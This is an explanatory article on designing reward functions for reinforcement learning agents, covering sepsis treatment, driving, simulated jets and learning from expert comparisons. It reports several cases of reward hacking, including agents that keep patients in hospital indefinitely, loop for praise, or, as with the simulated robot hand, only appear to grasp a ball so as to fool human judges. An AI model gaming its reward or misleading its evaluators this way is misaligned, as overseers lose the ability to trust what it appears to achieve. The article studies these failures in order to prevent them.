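Suppose a patient is stable on a vasopressor and ready to come off it and leave. The reward function gives 100 points when a patient leaves alive. A doctor says good blood pressure matters a little along the way, so the engineer adds 2 points for every four-hour step with the pressure in range. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

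If the agent lets her go now, it earns 100 points. If it keeps her on the drug for one more step and then lets her go, it earns

2 + 0.99 × 100 = 101

The same comparison recurs at every later step, so the best policy is never to let her leave. Keeping her on the drug forever is worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 200 points, twice as much as sending her home.

With half a point per step, waiting one more step would be worth 0.5 + 99 = 99.5, less than the 100 for discharge, so the agent would discharge her. The break-even weight is (1 − γ) × 100, which is 1 here and would be 10 if γ were 0.9. A doctor asked whether 2 points is reasonable next to 100 for survival cannot know that the answer depends on γ. But the doctor would object immediately if shown that the totals are 200 for a patient who never leaves and 100 for one who goes home.

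### Four hazards and a 30-point penalty

Three years before the Imperial College bedside simulation, some of the same researchers tried to make the AI Clinician safer by changing its reward. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and published research to define four hazardous choices, which covered giving too little and too much of each drug. Clinicians refined the definitions over several rounds. The researchers then counted how often doctors had made these choices in 984,269 recorded decisions.

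| Hazardous choice | Decisions where it could arise | Doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Blood pressure below 55: no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B. Blood pressure above 95: the highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| C. Blood pressure of 55 or less and low pressure in the central veins: no fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D. Normal or high blood pressure, high pressure in the central veins and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid: the highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

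The researchers subtracted 30 points for each hazardous choice in the training records and retrained the agent. They found by trial and error that 30 points was enough to change the policy.

Doctors had made 21,489 hazardous choices, or 2.2% of all decisions. (The rows add up to more, presumably because some decisions met two definitions.) The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 in the same situations and the retrained one 18,929. Festor and colleagues describe this as a 12% reduction compared with doctors. The original agent had already achieved about half of that reduction, and adding the penalty removed 1,150, or 6%, of its hazardous choices.

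So many hazardous choices may have remained partly because of how the penalty compares with the reward for survival. The agent loses 100 points if the patient dies and gains 100 if the patient survives, so, leaving discounting aside, a penalty of 30 offsets a gain of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival. The agent will accept the penalty if it estimates that a hazardous choice raises the chance of survival by more than that, and the earlier chart review showed that such estimates can rest on six patients. Clinicians can judge this trade-off much more easily than the number 30. Many would say that no estimate from a handful of records should justify leaving a patient with a blood pressure of 50 untreated.

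A hard limit would have reduced the number of decisions labelled unsafe to zero, but it would also have ruled out justified exceptions. Doctors sometimes keep blood pressure abnormally high on purpose, for example after certain brain haemorrhages. Festor and colleagues expect some of the decisions they labelled unsafe were deliberate choices like this.

### When doctors commit the hazard themselves

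Doctors made the first hazardous choice in 53.7% of the cases where they could have. That choice accounts for nearly three-quarters of all the hazardous choices they made, so the overall result depends heavily on whether it really is hazardous.

Festor and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and low lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The doctors may have tolerated a low reading because the patient was otherwise fairly well. Some dying patients also remained in the data despite the researchers' attempts to exclude them. If the doctors were often right to wait, the penalty taught the agent to treat people who didn't need it, which made its treatment worse even though the hazard count improved.

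The AI Clinician's developers had made a similar point in 2019 about the case in which their critics' agent recommended no treatment for a patient's low blood pressure. The 2022 definition counts the same advice as a hazard. Both positions are defensible, and the contrast shows that a rule reduced to two thresholds loses much of the clinical context.

The other difficulty is that the researchers tested the retrained agent on the hazards they had penalised, using the same records they had trained it on. The result shows that the penalty had some effect on the behaviour it targeted, but not whether the agent became safer in other ways. Festor and colleagues list hazards they didn't include, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure.

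The definition of the first hazard also leaves a loophole. The penalty applies only when a patient gets no vasopressor, so the agent can avoid it by recommending the smallest available dose. The retrained agent did recommend more low doses. Festor and colleagues suggest that it was correcting untreated low blood pressure, which may be true, but doses recommended only to avoid the penalty would raise the count in the same way.

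The estimated benefits are also hard to believe. On past records, the median value was 99.5 for the original agent, 90 for the retrained agent and 0 for the doctors. Again leaving discounting aside, 99.5 means almost every sepsis patient survives, while 0 means half of them die. In the data used to build the original agent, 22.5% of patients died. Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalty made the agent safer without seriously harming its performance, but estimates this far from reality can't support the claim about performance.

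Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, started from a map of how doctors would use a sepsis agent and looked for what could go wrong. The major hazard they chose to design against was a sudden change in the vasopressor dose. Each dose might be acceptable on its own, so a rule against sudden changes has to compare consecutive doses. An engineer who saw only a list of safe doses would have had no reason to add such a rule.

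### Thirty people who knew reinforcement learning

Trial and error is the normal way to write a reward function. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function that way. To see what goes wrong, the researchers watched 30 people write reward functions by trial and error. The participants came from four American universities, and most were doctoral students. All had used reinforcement learning, researched it or passed a course that covered it in depth, so none were domain experts in the sense used here.

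The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent counted as fed if it had eaten in the previous step, and it couldn't eat while thirsty. At each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim was to be fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a training algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise would have worked.

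One participant ranked the situations from best to worst:

| | Not thirsty | Thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | 1.0 | −0.35 |
| Hungry | 0.3 | −1.0 |

The best policy under these numbers is to stand by the water and drink for the whole game, even though the numbers look sensible. The agent collects about 0.3 points a step there, while a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 a step. As with the patient who never leaves hospital, the agent earns more by staying somewhere tolerable than by completing the task.

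Booth and colleagues called a reward function valid if the best policy under it did as well at the real task as the best possible policy. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 participants' final reward functions (83%) were valid, but only 14 (47%) were valid in every layout. Most participants (83%) indicated that they had judged how good each situation was by itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

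Fifteen of the 22 participants (68%) also *overfitted* their reward functions, meaning that they had tried and discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant replaced a reward that scored 138,092 over the whole of training with one that scored 1,031. The 68% is a generous count, because the better result could come from an algorithm the participant wasn't using. But a separate experiment with 5,196 reward functions also showed that a reward's performance can depend on the training settings. The researchers ranked the functions by how well agents learned the task, and the ranking with a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking with 0.8 (a correlation of 0.07). If an engineer changes the discount factor after a clinician has approved a set of weights, the approval may no longer be a good guide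 to how well the agent will learn the task.

Most of these participants made this short-sighted mistake even though they knew about reinforcement learning. Nobody tested clinicians, so we can't conclude that they would do equally well. They could easily make the same mistake, because a developer who asks them to rate patients' conditions from −1 to 1 encourages it. Booth and colleagues note that an earlier study found the same habit in people without technical training. Asking clinicians to compare whole hospital stays would be safer.

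### Checks drawn from faulty driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on self-driving agents and examined ten of them closely. They then proposed eight checks for reward functions.

| Possible fault | How to look for it |
|---|---|
| Rewarding a method | Find points for a way of driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, instead of a result |
| Wrong ranking | Compare the totals for two trips that everyone would rank the same way |
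| Wrong attitude to risk | Calculate how often a car could crash before staying parked would score higher |
| Loophole | Take a trip with a bad habit, remove the habit and see whether the score falls |
| Missing outcome | List what matters and see what earns no points |
| Double counting | Look for two terms that measure the same result |
| Trial and error | Find out whether the developers adjusted the reward until the agent looked good |
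| Incomplete description | Check that the reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a run are all on paper |

Failing any of the first four reveals a fault, while failing one of the others is a warning.

Knox and colleagues could calculate totals for nine of the ten reward functions. Seven of these failed the ranking check, giving more points to a car that drove halfway to its destination and crashed than to a car that stayed parked.

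The risk check caught the other two. Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs 50. Driving and staying parked are worth the same when the chance p of completing the trip satisfies

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

so p is 5/6. Under this reward function, a car that crashes on one trip in seven should still go out. None of the nine published functions demanded driving as safe as the researchers' estimate for a drunk teenager aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

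Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic penalty for crashing can make a beginner agent refuse to move. They suggest starting with a smaller penalty as a temporary training aid and raising it as the agent improves, while keeping the true reward fixed. A domain expert could then review the true reward once without following every adjustment. But all eight teams that described their methods had instead tuned a single reward until the agent drove satisfactorily.

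A domain expert can do the checks on ranking, risk and missing outcomes without writing code, as long as an engineer calculates the totals. A driving instructor can say that parking is better than crashing, and a doctor can say that sending a healthy patient home is better than keeping her in hospital. Finding loopholes is harder, because people usually don't think of one until a trained agent exploits it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that it is impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in a task as complex as driving, and calls for automatic tools.

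### Scoring agreement with an expert's ranking

Comparing two trips gives a yes or no. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn many such comparisons into a score. An expert ranks some trajectories, the engineer ranks the same ones by their total reward, and the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well the two rankings agree:

σ = (P − Q) ÷ √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

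P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the ranking by reward, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Their example uses the car from the risk calculation above and adds a reckless driver who completes 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10%. The reckless driver averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the reward function ranks a safe trip first, then the reckless driver, the parked car and the crash. Most people would put the parked car ahead of the reckless driver. The other five of the six pairs are in the same order in both rankings, so σ = (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

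The two rankings differ only on the pair that matters for safety, but the coefficient weights every pair equally. An overcautious reward function that ranked the parked car above a safe trip but ranked every other pair correctly would also score 0.67. An expert therefore needs to see which pairs the rankings differ on as well as the score.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning, using the food-and-water task. Participants saw pairs of reward functions and chose the one in each pair that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. When they had only the reward functions and the ranking, 65% of their choices were the function that trained better agents. The figure was 93% when they also had the score, and 95% when they had the score and a chart of the two rankings.

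In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight weights for an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. The six who saw the score produced agents that landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the five who didn't. With groups this small, a few people determine the result. The 20% and its margin of error would be the same if one person's weights had worked perfectly and the other four people's had failed completely. Even with the score, participants adjusted the weights an average of 44 times. The researchers then trained reward functions directly from the comparisons.

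No domain expert took part in either study. In the first, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own scoring rule, and in the second, one of the researchers compared the clips. The experiments show that an engineer can make good use of a reliable ranking, but not whether a doctor's ranking would be reliable or how long she would take to produce it.

### Turning an expert's words into code

A language model can write a reward function from a plain description, so experts don't need an engineer to write it. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this with ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Some women stop listening. Health workers can phone them, but there are too few to call everyone, so an agent decides whom to call. Each time the non-profit's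 priorities change, the agent needs a new reward function.

In one system, someone types a request, such as giving priority to older mothers. A language model receives the request and a list of the attributes recorded for each woman, and writes reward functions as code. A program trains an agent with each function in a simulation based on records of 7,668 mothers, then reports which groups of women ended up listening. The language model picks the result that best fits the request and tries again.

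The researchers wrote 16 requests and, for each, a reward function that expressed its intended meaning. On a scale where 0 is calling women at random and 1 is an agent trained on the intended function, the system averaged 0.93. The old reward, which valued all women equally, averaged 0.57. All of these results come from simulation.

The examples of generated code are less reassuring than the average result. For the request about older mothers, the intended function gave 21 times as much reward when a woman in the oldest group listened as when any other woman did. The language model's first attempt gave 1.7 times as much, and its revision after reviewing its own results gave 1.2 times as much. The revision favored the right group, but only slightly.

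Another request concerned "technically challenged" women, by which the researchers meant those who relied on a husband's or relative's phone. The model's first attempt also included women who couldn't read or who preferred evening calls. Its revised version counted only women who used a husband's phone and had also joined through certain organisations. Behari and colleagues report that agents still performed reasonably on such requests, perhaps because the wrong characteristics tended to occur in the same women as the right ones. A good overall result can therefore hide a misunderstanding that might show up only when the programme moves to a region where the characteristics no longer occur together.

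Later systems improved how reward code is written more than how it is checked. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes methods that use summaries of training to revise the code, and newer ones that revise it without retraining the agent each time. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a system that tests whether the generated code runs and returns output of the right shape and type. A function that rewards keeping patients in hospital forever would pass these tests. The survey adds that the code must also reflect the original intent, which a compiler cannot test.

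*GRACE* (2025) infers readable reward code from an expert's behaviour, without a description of the task. This might help experts who can't put a goal into words, but it also means there is no written request to compare the code with.

### medR and the clinicians who check it

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, present medR, a system that writes reward functions for treating sepsis, setting ventilators and dosing dialysis. A language model gets statistics on everything in the patient records and chooses the measurements that matter, giving a reason for each. It does this several times and keeps the measurements it chooses most often. Clinicians check the list and the reasons. The model then writes many candidate reward functions, and a program selects one using three statistics calculated from past records.

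The design deals with the problem of the patient who never leaves. Xu and colleagues warn that a rule like "+1 if blood pressure is in range" will probably lead to reward hacking. medR gives each patient a health score Φ and rewards the change in it, minus a cost for treatment:

reward = γΦ(next) − Φ(now) − λ × treatment cost

If the potential Φ stays at 2 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the shaping reward at each step is 1.98 − 2 = −0.02, so the agent no longer gains reward by keeping a stable patient in the same state.

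But the formula has a less obvious consequence. If the agent trains with the same γ, every health score between the first and the last cancels out when the rewards are added up over a stay of T steps:

total = γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start) − λ × (discounted treatment costs)

medR also shrinks Φ as time passes, to discourage long stays. Late in a long stay, the patient's final condition may therefore be worth very little while every treatment still costs points, and an agent could gain by withholding treatment. Whether that happens depends on how quickly the generated code shrinks Φ and how large it makes λ. A clinician who had approved blood pressure and lactate as sensible things to measure would have seen neither.

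The results don't show whether the reward functions are good. Xu and colleagues estimated each policy's value from past records, but the reward they used for scoring also came from a language model, though a different one. For sepsis, the best version of medR scored −12.4, compared with −54.5 for the clinicians' decisions and −28.7 for an agent whose reward GPT-5 had written from a bare task description. A hand-made reward based on a standard organ-failure score got −13.1, too close to medR's result to tell which is better. For dialysis, medR did about as well as a reward for survival alone, with margins of error of nearly 20 points either way.

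### Who verifies the translation

In these systems, software confirms that the code runs, clinicians approve the list of measurements, and a language model compares its own results with the request. The weights can still be wrong after these checks, as they were for the older mothers. Behari and colleagues say that health experts should monitor which groups benefit and step in when a request is unclear. That would probably catch a priority that had almost vanished, if the experts knew roughly what the numbers should be.

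An expert could also rank a dozen hospital stays before anyone writes the code, and an engineer could then calculate how well each generated function agrees with that ranking. Muslimani and colleagues found that 12 trajectories gave nearly the same score as 1,200 in their small grid, though a hospital would surely need more. This would test the weights, the discount factor and the code together without the expert having to read them. She should write down her ranking before she sees the totals, for the same reason that reviewers of the strategy-game agent had to predict its move before watching it.

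The choice of hospital stays matters more than their number. If all of them end in discharge or death within a week, even a perfect score won't show whether the reward function works for a patient who stays indefinitely. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including trajectories from agents partly trained on different reward functions, which are likely to contain behaviour that no doctor would think of. For a treatment agent, those trajectories would have to come from a simulator, and the doctor would first have to decide whether she trusted the simulator.

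## Reward functions learned from experts' comparisons and feedback

When a doctor ranks hospital stays to check someone else's reward function, a program can use the same rankings to learn a new one. It searches for rewards that give the preferred stays higher totals, so nobody has to write a formula. The program learns from *preference comparisons*, which are judgements of which of two trajectories is better. Companies use the same method to train language models on people's approval.

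### Why comparing is easier than explaining

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, wanted to capture the skill of fast-jet pilots in software. They point out that experts can recognise good handling but can't always explain why it is good. Two pilots may agree that chasing another aircraft requires balancing a quick response against smooth flying, but disagree about what counts as smooth.

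Asking the pilots for marks out of ten would create another difficulty. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) explains that a rater has to keep the scale in mind, and that the scale tends to drift. A comparison needs no scale, so researchers can also pool answers from experts who would not have agreed on one. The building managers who couldn't quantify how bad a small temperature violation was could probably have said which of two days was worse.

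The drawback of comparisons is that each one provides very little information. A pilot can state a minimum safe altitude in five seconds, while a program may need dozens of comparisons to infer it. Bewley and colleagues treat the pilot's knowledge as if none of it could be put into words, but they acknowledge that some of it can, and they expect real applications to combine comparisons with written rules.

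### From a choice to a reward

Let G(A) and G(B) be the summed rewards of two trajectories. The standard model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, assumes that the judge tends to prefer the higher sum but sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when the sums are close. More exactly, the odds of choosing A grow by the same factor with every extra point of difference:

P ÷ (1 − P) = exp[(G(A) − G(B)) ÷ β]

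Here P is the probability that the judge prefers A, and β says how error-prone the judge is. Solving for P gives a logistic function of the difference:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−(G(A) − G(B)) ÷ β])

Equal sums give 50%, and a very large difference gives almost 0% or 100%.

In one of Bewley and colleagues' tasks, a jet has to chase another aircraft for 20 seconds. Ignoring the other terms in the score, it loses one point per second for each unit by which its distance differs from 20, and 100 points for each second below an altitude of 50. Flight A stays 25 units away throughout, so its total is −5 × 20 = −100. Flight B stays 22 units away but dips too low for one second, so its total is −40 − 100 = −140. If β is 20, the judge prefers A with probability

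1 ÷ (1 + exp[−40 ÷ 20]) ≈ 88%

A learning program infers the rewards from the judge's choices. Suppose it has learned the distance rule but not the altitude rule. It scores flight A at −100 and flight B at −40, and predicts only a 5% chance that the judge will choose A. When the judge does choose A, the program's penalty is −ln 0.05, or about 3. With the altitude rule, the penalty would have been −ln 0.88, or about 0.1. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the sum of these penalties across all the comparisons.

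Comparisons between runs of equal length can't determine whether the reward should include a constant amount for each second. If every flight lasts 20 seconds, adding a point per second raises both sums by 20 and leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The extra point would matter a great deal in a task that the agent can prolong, as with the patient who never goes home, so there the judge would have to compare runs of different lengths.

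People may not judge clips by their summed reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which *regret* predicted people's choices between short clips better than summed reward did. Regret is the amount by which the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. Suppose one clip shows a very sick patient with low blood pressure getting exactly the right treatment, and another shows a nearly healthy patient getting a careless dose. A doctor judging the decisions will prefer the first clip. A program that assumes she is judging summed reward will shift its rewards in favour of low blood pressure.

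### Two hundred flights and a readable reward

Bewley and colleagues simulated three tasks: joining another jet in formation, chasing one that turns erratically, and approaching a runway. With the help of engineers who had worked on aerospace simulation, they chose 30 measurements to describe each second of flight, such as altitude, roll and distance to the other jet. Training then repeated the following cycle:

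1. The agent makes a flight, planning ten seconds ahead to score well on the current reward function.
2. A judge compares the flight with a few randomly chosen earlier ones.
3. A program builds a new reward function from all the comparisons so far.

The reward function is a *reward tree*, a branching series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the altitude below 50?" Each path through the questions ends at a leaf, which holds a reward. To build the tree, the program first finds the score for each whole flight that best explains the comparisons under the logistic model. It then spreads each score evenly over the flight. A 20-second flight with a score of −40 contributes −2 per second, and one with a score of −100 contributes −5. A leaf that contains three seconds of the better flight and one second of the worse gets their average:

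(3 × −2 + 1 × −5) ÷ 4 = −2.75

The program keeps adding the question that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong, and finally prunes questions that contribute little.

Formulas, rather than pilots, made the comparisons. Each task had its own formula, like the one for chasing, which made 1,000 comparisons of 200 flights in each of ten repeats. Bewley and colleagues used formulas because real pilots' time is expensive and because a formula provides a right answer to check against. They also ran the same process with a neural network in place of the tree. The table shows how much performance the agent lost, on a scale where 0% matches an agent given the task's formula and 100% matches random flying.

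| Task | Neural network (median) | Reward tree (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Formation | 0% | 12% |
| Chase | −3% | 4% |
| Landing | 1% | 5% |

(A negative loss means that the agent did slightly better with the learned reward than with the formula, perhaps because the learned one gave more helpful guidance along the way.)

Using the tree lowers performance somewhat, but not much outside the formation task. Neither method's performance dropped much when the judge made only a quarter as many comparisons, or when up to about 20% of its answers were wrong.

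### What the tree got wrong

Bewley and colleagues examined the best tree for the chase task, which had 17 leaves. It included the altitude limit of 50, and the agent trained on it broke that limit in only eight of 500 flights. But the ideal distance from the other jet was 20, and the lowest distance threshold in the tree was 43.3. All else being equal, the tree therefore rewarded flying two units from the other jet as much as flying 20 units from it.

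A pilot reading the tree would probably object at once, because two units might mean a collision. Nobody could have read the same fault in a neural network, and the test scores didn't reveal it, because the agent trained on this tree slightly outperformed the one trained on the formula. The formula itself penalizes collisions rather lightly. It deducts 20 points per second at a distance of zero, the same as for trailing 40 units behind and a fifth of the penalty for flying too low. The researchers had spent several hours checking that their formulas led to reasonable-looking flights, but a formula can do that and still set penalties no pilot would agree with.

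They also found a leaf whose reward was based on one second of a single flight. The flight was the eighth best of the 200, but during that second the jet was more than 73 units from its target. The program spreads a flight's score evenly, so a bad moment in a good flight had received undeserved credit.

The tree also lets a reader trace a reward back to the choices behind it. The low reward for flying below 50 came from 30 seconds in four flights. In all 49 comparisons between one of these flights and a flight that stayed in the neighbouring, higher region, the judge preferred the flight that stayed in the higher region. A pilot who disagreed with a rule could look up which of her answers produced it and perhaps retract some.

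However, the people reading this tree had designed the method and knew the formula it was supposed to match. A pilot would have to notice that a distance rule was missing from a tree with 17 leaves without being told the right distance, and the experiment didn't test whether pilots could do this. Bewley and colleagues call for studies with real experts.

### The hand that seemed to hold the ball

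The wrong answers in those experiments were mostly random, and random mistakes tend to cancel out over a thousand comparisons, unlike mistakes that every judge makes in the same way. The best-known example of a shared mistake involves a simulated robot hand in early work on human preferences (Christiano et al., 2017). People watched through a camera view and judged the hand's attempts to grasp a ball, and the hand learned to position itself so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

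The learned reward did not distinguish real grasps from fake ones because they looked identical on camera. Judges who see no difference will choose each about half the time, and the program will give both equal rewards. The agent then learns whichever is easier. Suppose an apparent grasp earns 10 points, and the half-trained hand succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a real grasp but 95% of its attempts at a fake one. Attempts at a real grasp then earn 3 points on average, and attempts at a fake one earn 9.5. Another ten thousand comparisons from the same camera would not help, because the judges' sensitivity (d′) to the difference is zero.

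This is reward hacking, even though nobody wrote the reward function by hand. The remedy is a better view, such as a second camera or a contact sensor, and domain experts are well placed to say which view would show whether the agent has done the task. An operator who knows that a temperature sensor sometimes sticks won't prefer one day's cooling over another's based on that sensor alone.

Bewley and colleagues could not have run into this problem in their experiments, because they used a formula with the exact distance and altitude as inputs instead of a human judge. A pilot watching a replay from one angle might misjudge both.

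### Praise as a message and praise as income

With comparisons, people judge a run after it has finished. Many people would find it more natural to praise good moves and scold bad ones as the agent acts. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) found in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* that this can go badly wrong.

People recruited online trained virtual dogs on a square of nine tiles. The dog started in the bottom left corner and was supposed to reach a house in the top right by walking up the left side and along the top, avoiding the garden on the other four tiles. Feedback ranged from −1 for a mild electric shock to +1 for a few treats, with scolding halfway to −1 and praise halfway to +1.

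Suppose an owner gives one point for each correct move, including a move out of the garden, and takes one away for each step into the garden. Going straight home takes four moves (up, up, right, right) and earns 4 points. But the dog can also go up, up, right, down, down, left, which brings it back to where it started:

1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2

If the dog has ten moves, it earns 6 points by doing a lap before it goes home. If there is no limit, it can circle forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 4.1 points and going home is worth 3.4, so an agent that maximises its points will never enter the house.

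To make the lap worthless, the owner would have to subtract 2 points for each step into the garden, twice the strongest punishment on the scale. Rewarding the dog only for reaching the house would be simpler. The owner could also reward progress and subtract the same amount for moving back, as medR does with a patient's health score.

The real participants behaved much like this owner. In one experiment, 39 of them gave feedback on single moves by 24 different dogs. Their feedback for the six moves of the lap added up to +1.20 on average. The researchers also asked whether a dog would prefer, for instance, two scoldings and three lots of praise to nothing at all. Based partly on these answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would gain from repeating.

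Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to tell the learner which move was right and expect it to work out the rest, which is a sensible way to teach someone who understands it. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports related experiments in which people expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveyed the message. A review, *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, describes trainers whose negative feedback sometimes meant that the agent should correct what it had just done. A virtual cook that responded to negative feedback by undoing its last action learned to bake a cake with fewer failures.

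In a later experiment by Ho and colleagues, 180 people each trained one virtual dog that learned from their feedback. Some dogs' programs maximised feedback, while others treated it as evidence about which move the trainer wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as evidence learned consistently to go into the house. Simulated trainers with a suitable system of rewards could teach the task to every program. The human trainers, however, didn't reduce their praise for moves along the path when a dog was exploiting that praise.

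Praise did fade when the dog behaved well. In another version of the experiment, 41 people trained a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve regardless of feedback. After the dog had done the task perfectly for seven days in a row, the feedback for the lap averaged only 0.19, which is not significantly different from zero. Praise that fades once the dog behaves well does little to help with a dog that is already going round in circles.

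The participants were lay people, so it is unclear how professionals would do. Flight instructors and senior doctors have spent years giving feedback to trainees who understand it as a message, which could strengthen their habit of using feedback this way. Changing the program is probably easier than changing the expert. The program could treat "good" as a statement that the move was correct rather than as points to collect.

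An agent trained on comparisons can still loop. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained an agent to water tomatoes in a small grid, where only the first visit to each tomato counts. In many of the 1,800 comparisons, the better run had more visits to tomatoes, and nothing in the comparisons showed that a second visit to the same plant was worthless. The learned reward function therefore rewarded every visit, and the agent went to one tomato and stayed there.

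### Repairing a written reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' own method starts from a reward function that somebody has already written, on the theory that most of it is right. They note that correcting such a function by hand takes knowledge of reinforcement learning that many domain experts don't have. In their method, the expert only has to compare runs:

1. A program trains an agent on the written reward.
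2. It records runs by this agent and by a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a handful of example runs.
3. A judge compares pairs of runs, with one from each source in every pair.
4. The program learns a correction and adds it to the written reward.
5. It trains a new agent on the corrected reward, and the cycle repeats.

The fourth step is the most ingenious. The tomato grid has a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered when they aren't, and the written reward function gives the agent points for visiting it. Suppose a run spent at the sprinkler scores 90 points, while the reference policy waters three tomatoes and scores 3. The judge prefers the reference run. The program could fit this preference by adding 88 points to the reference run or subtracting 88 from the sprinkler run.

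If it adds them, the next agent will copy the reference policy and stop at three tomatoes. The program therefore pays a penalty for changing the score of the preferred run, and also for changing either score when the written reward already ranks the pair correctly. What remains is to take points away from the sprinkler. The penalties shrink as the program collects more pairs that the written reward got right, in case the original reward had other faults. Without them, the repaired agents did worse and were less stable in all four of the researchers' tests:

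| Task | What the agent did under the written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Kept strict lockdowns when infections were low | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin for type 1 diabetes | Saved money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Driving a fleet of cars joining a motorway | Blocked the slip road so that traffic already on the motorway stayed fast | 361 |
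| Watering tomatoes | Stayed at the sprinkler | 361 |

After two rounds, the repaired agents outperformed those from every competing method in three of the four tasks, and in the motorway task they matched agents whose reward came entirely from comparisons. By the end, they outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. The reference policy didn't have to be good, and one that acted at random worked about as well, because it mainly provides a contrast.

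The researchers generated all the feedback from the true reward function, not from real people, and say that collecting so many judgements from experts would be prohibitively costly. At a minute per comparison, a single round would take six hours with 361 comparisons and more than a hundred hours with 6,241. The 6,241 pairs come from only 79 runs of each kind, so an expert could perhaps sort the 158 runs into a few grades and let a program work out most of the comparisons.

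The greater concern is that a simulated judge can't be fooled, because it has access to the number of tomatoes the agent has watered. A person looking at the garden would see wet plants wherever the agent had visited the sprinkler, and might prefer the runs that need correcting. Likewise, someone comparing clips of the motorway would notice the blocked slip road only if the clips showed it. The experiments show that the method can repair a reward once the judge recognises the bad behaviour.

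The method also needs fairly reliable answers. Performance in the tomato task fell when the researchers doubled the noise, which meant that a pair the judge had been getting right 90% of the time was now judged correctly only 75% of the time. The insulin reward stopped working properly when they trained an agent on it for much longer than they had during the repair, presumably because the agent had time to find and exploit remaining faults. The method also couldn't repair a reward function that started out random.

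Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, with error-free judgements and several other idealised assumptions, an agent that has stopped changing between rounds is at least as good as the reference policy. This guarantee can be weak because every comparison includes a reference run. Once the agent reliably beats the reference, the judge and the reward function agree, and the corrections stop. In a small example the researchers construct, this leaves the agent permanently with the second-best option. An expert who can see that the agent is merely adequate cannot express this unless she is given a better run to compare it with.

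The correction is also a neural network, so an expert can't check it by reading it. Fitting it as a reward tree might solve this, but neither team tried that.

### What a demonstration leaves out

Experts can also do the task themselves while a program infers what they were trying to achieve, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The program looks for a reward function under which the expert's choices would be the best available, and usually many reward functions fit.

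*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which is about robots that demonstrate their skills to people, argues that demonstrations work only if they form an informative set. In one of its examples, a delivery robot must choose between mud and a long detour. The same problem arises when a person is the demonstrator. Suppose the person's reward function subtracts 1 for each metre of clear ground and m for each metre of mud. Someone who crosses two metres of mud to avoid walking eight clear metres around it has shown that 2m is at most 8, so m is at most 4. Mud might still be only slightly worse than clear ground, or no worse. If she later walks six clear metres around a similar patch, m must be at least 3. The second demonstration is far more useful than ten more like the first, but a demonstrator needs some understanding of the method to know that.

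The demonstrator's intention also matters. The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* reports that people who are teaching tend to choose behaviour that makes their preferences clear, even if it isn't the best way to do the task. A program that assumes they are doing the task as well as they can will misread those preferences. Hospital records have the opposite problem, since the doctors were treating patients, not teaching. The records don't show, for example, whether a doctor who left low blood pressure untreated did so deliberately.

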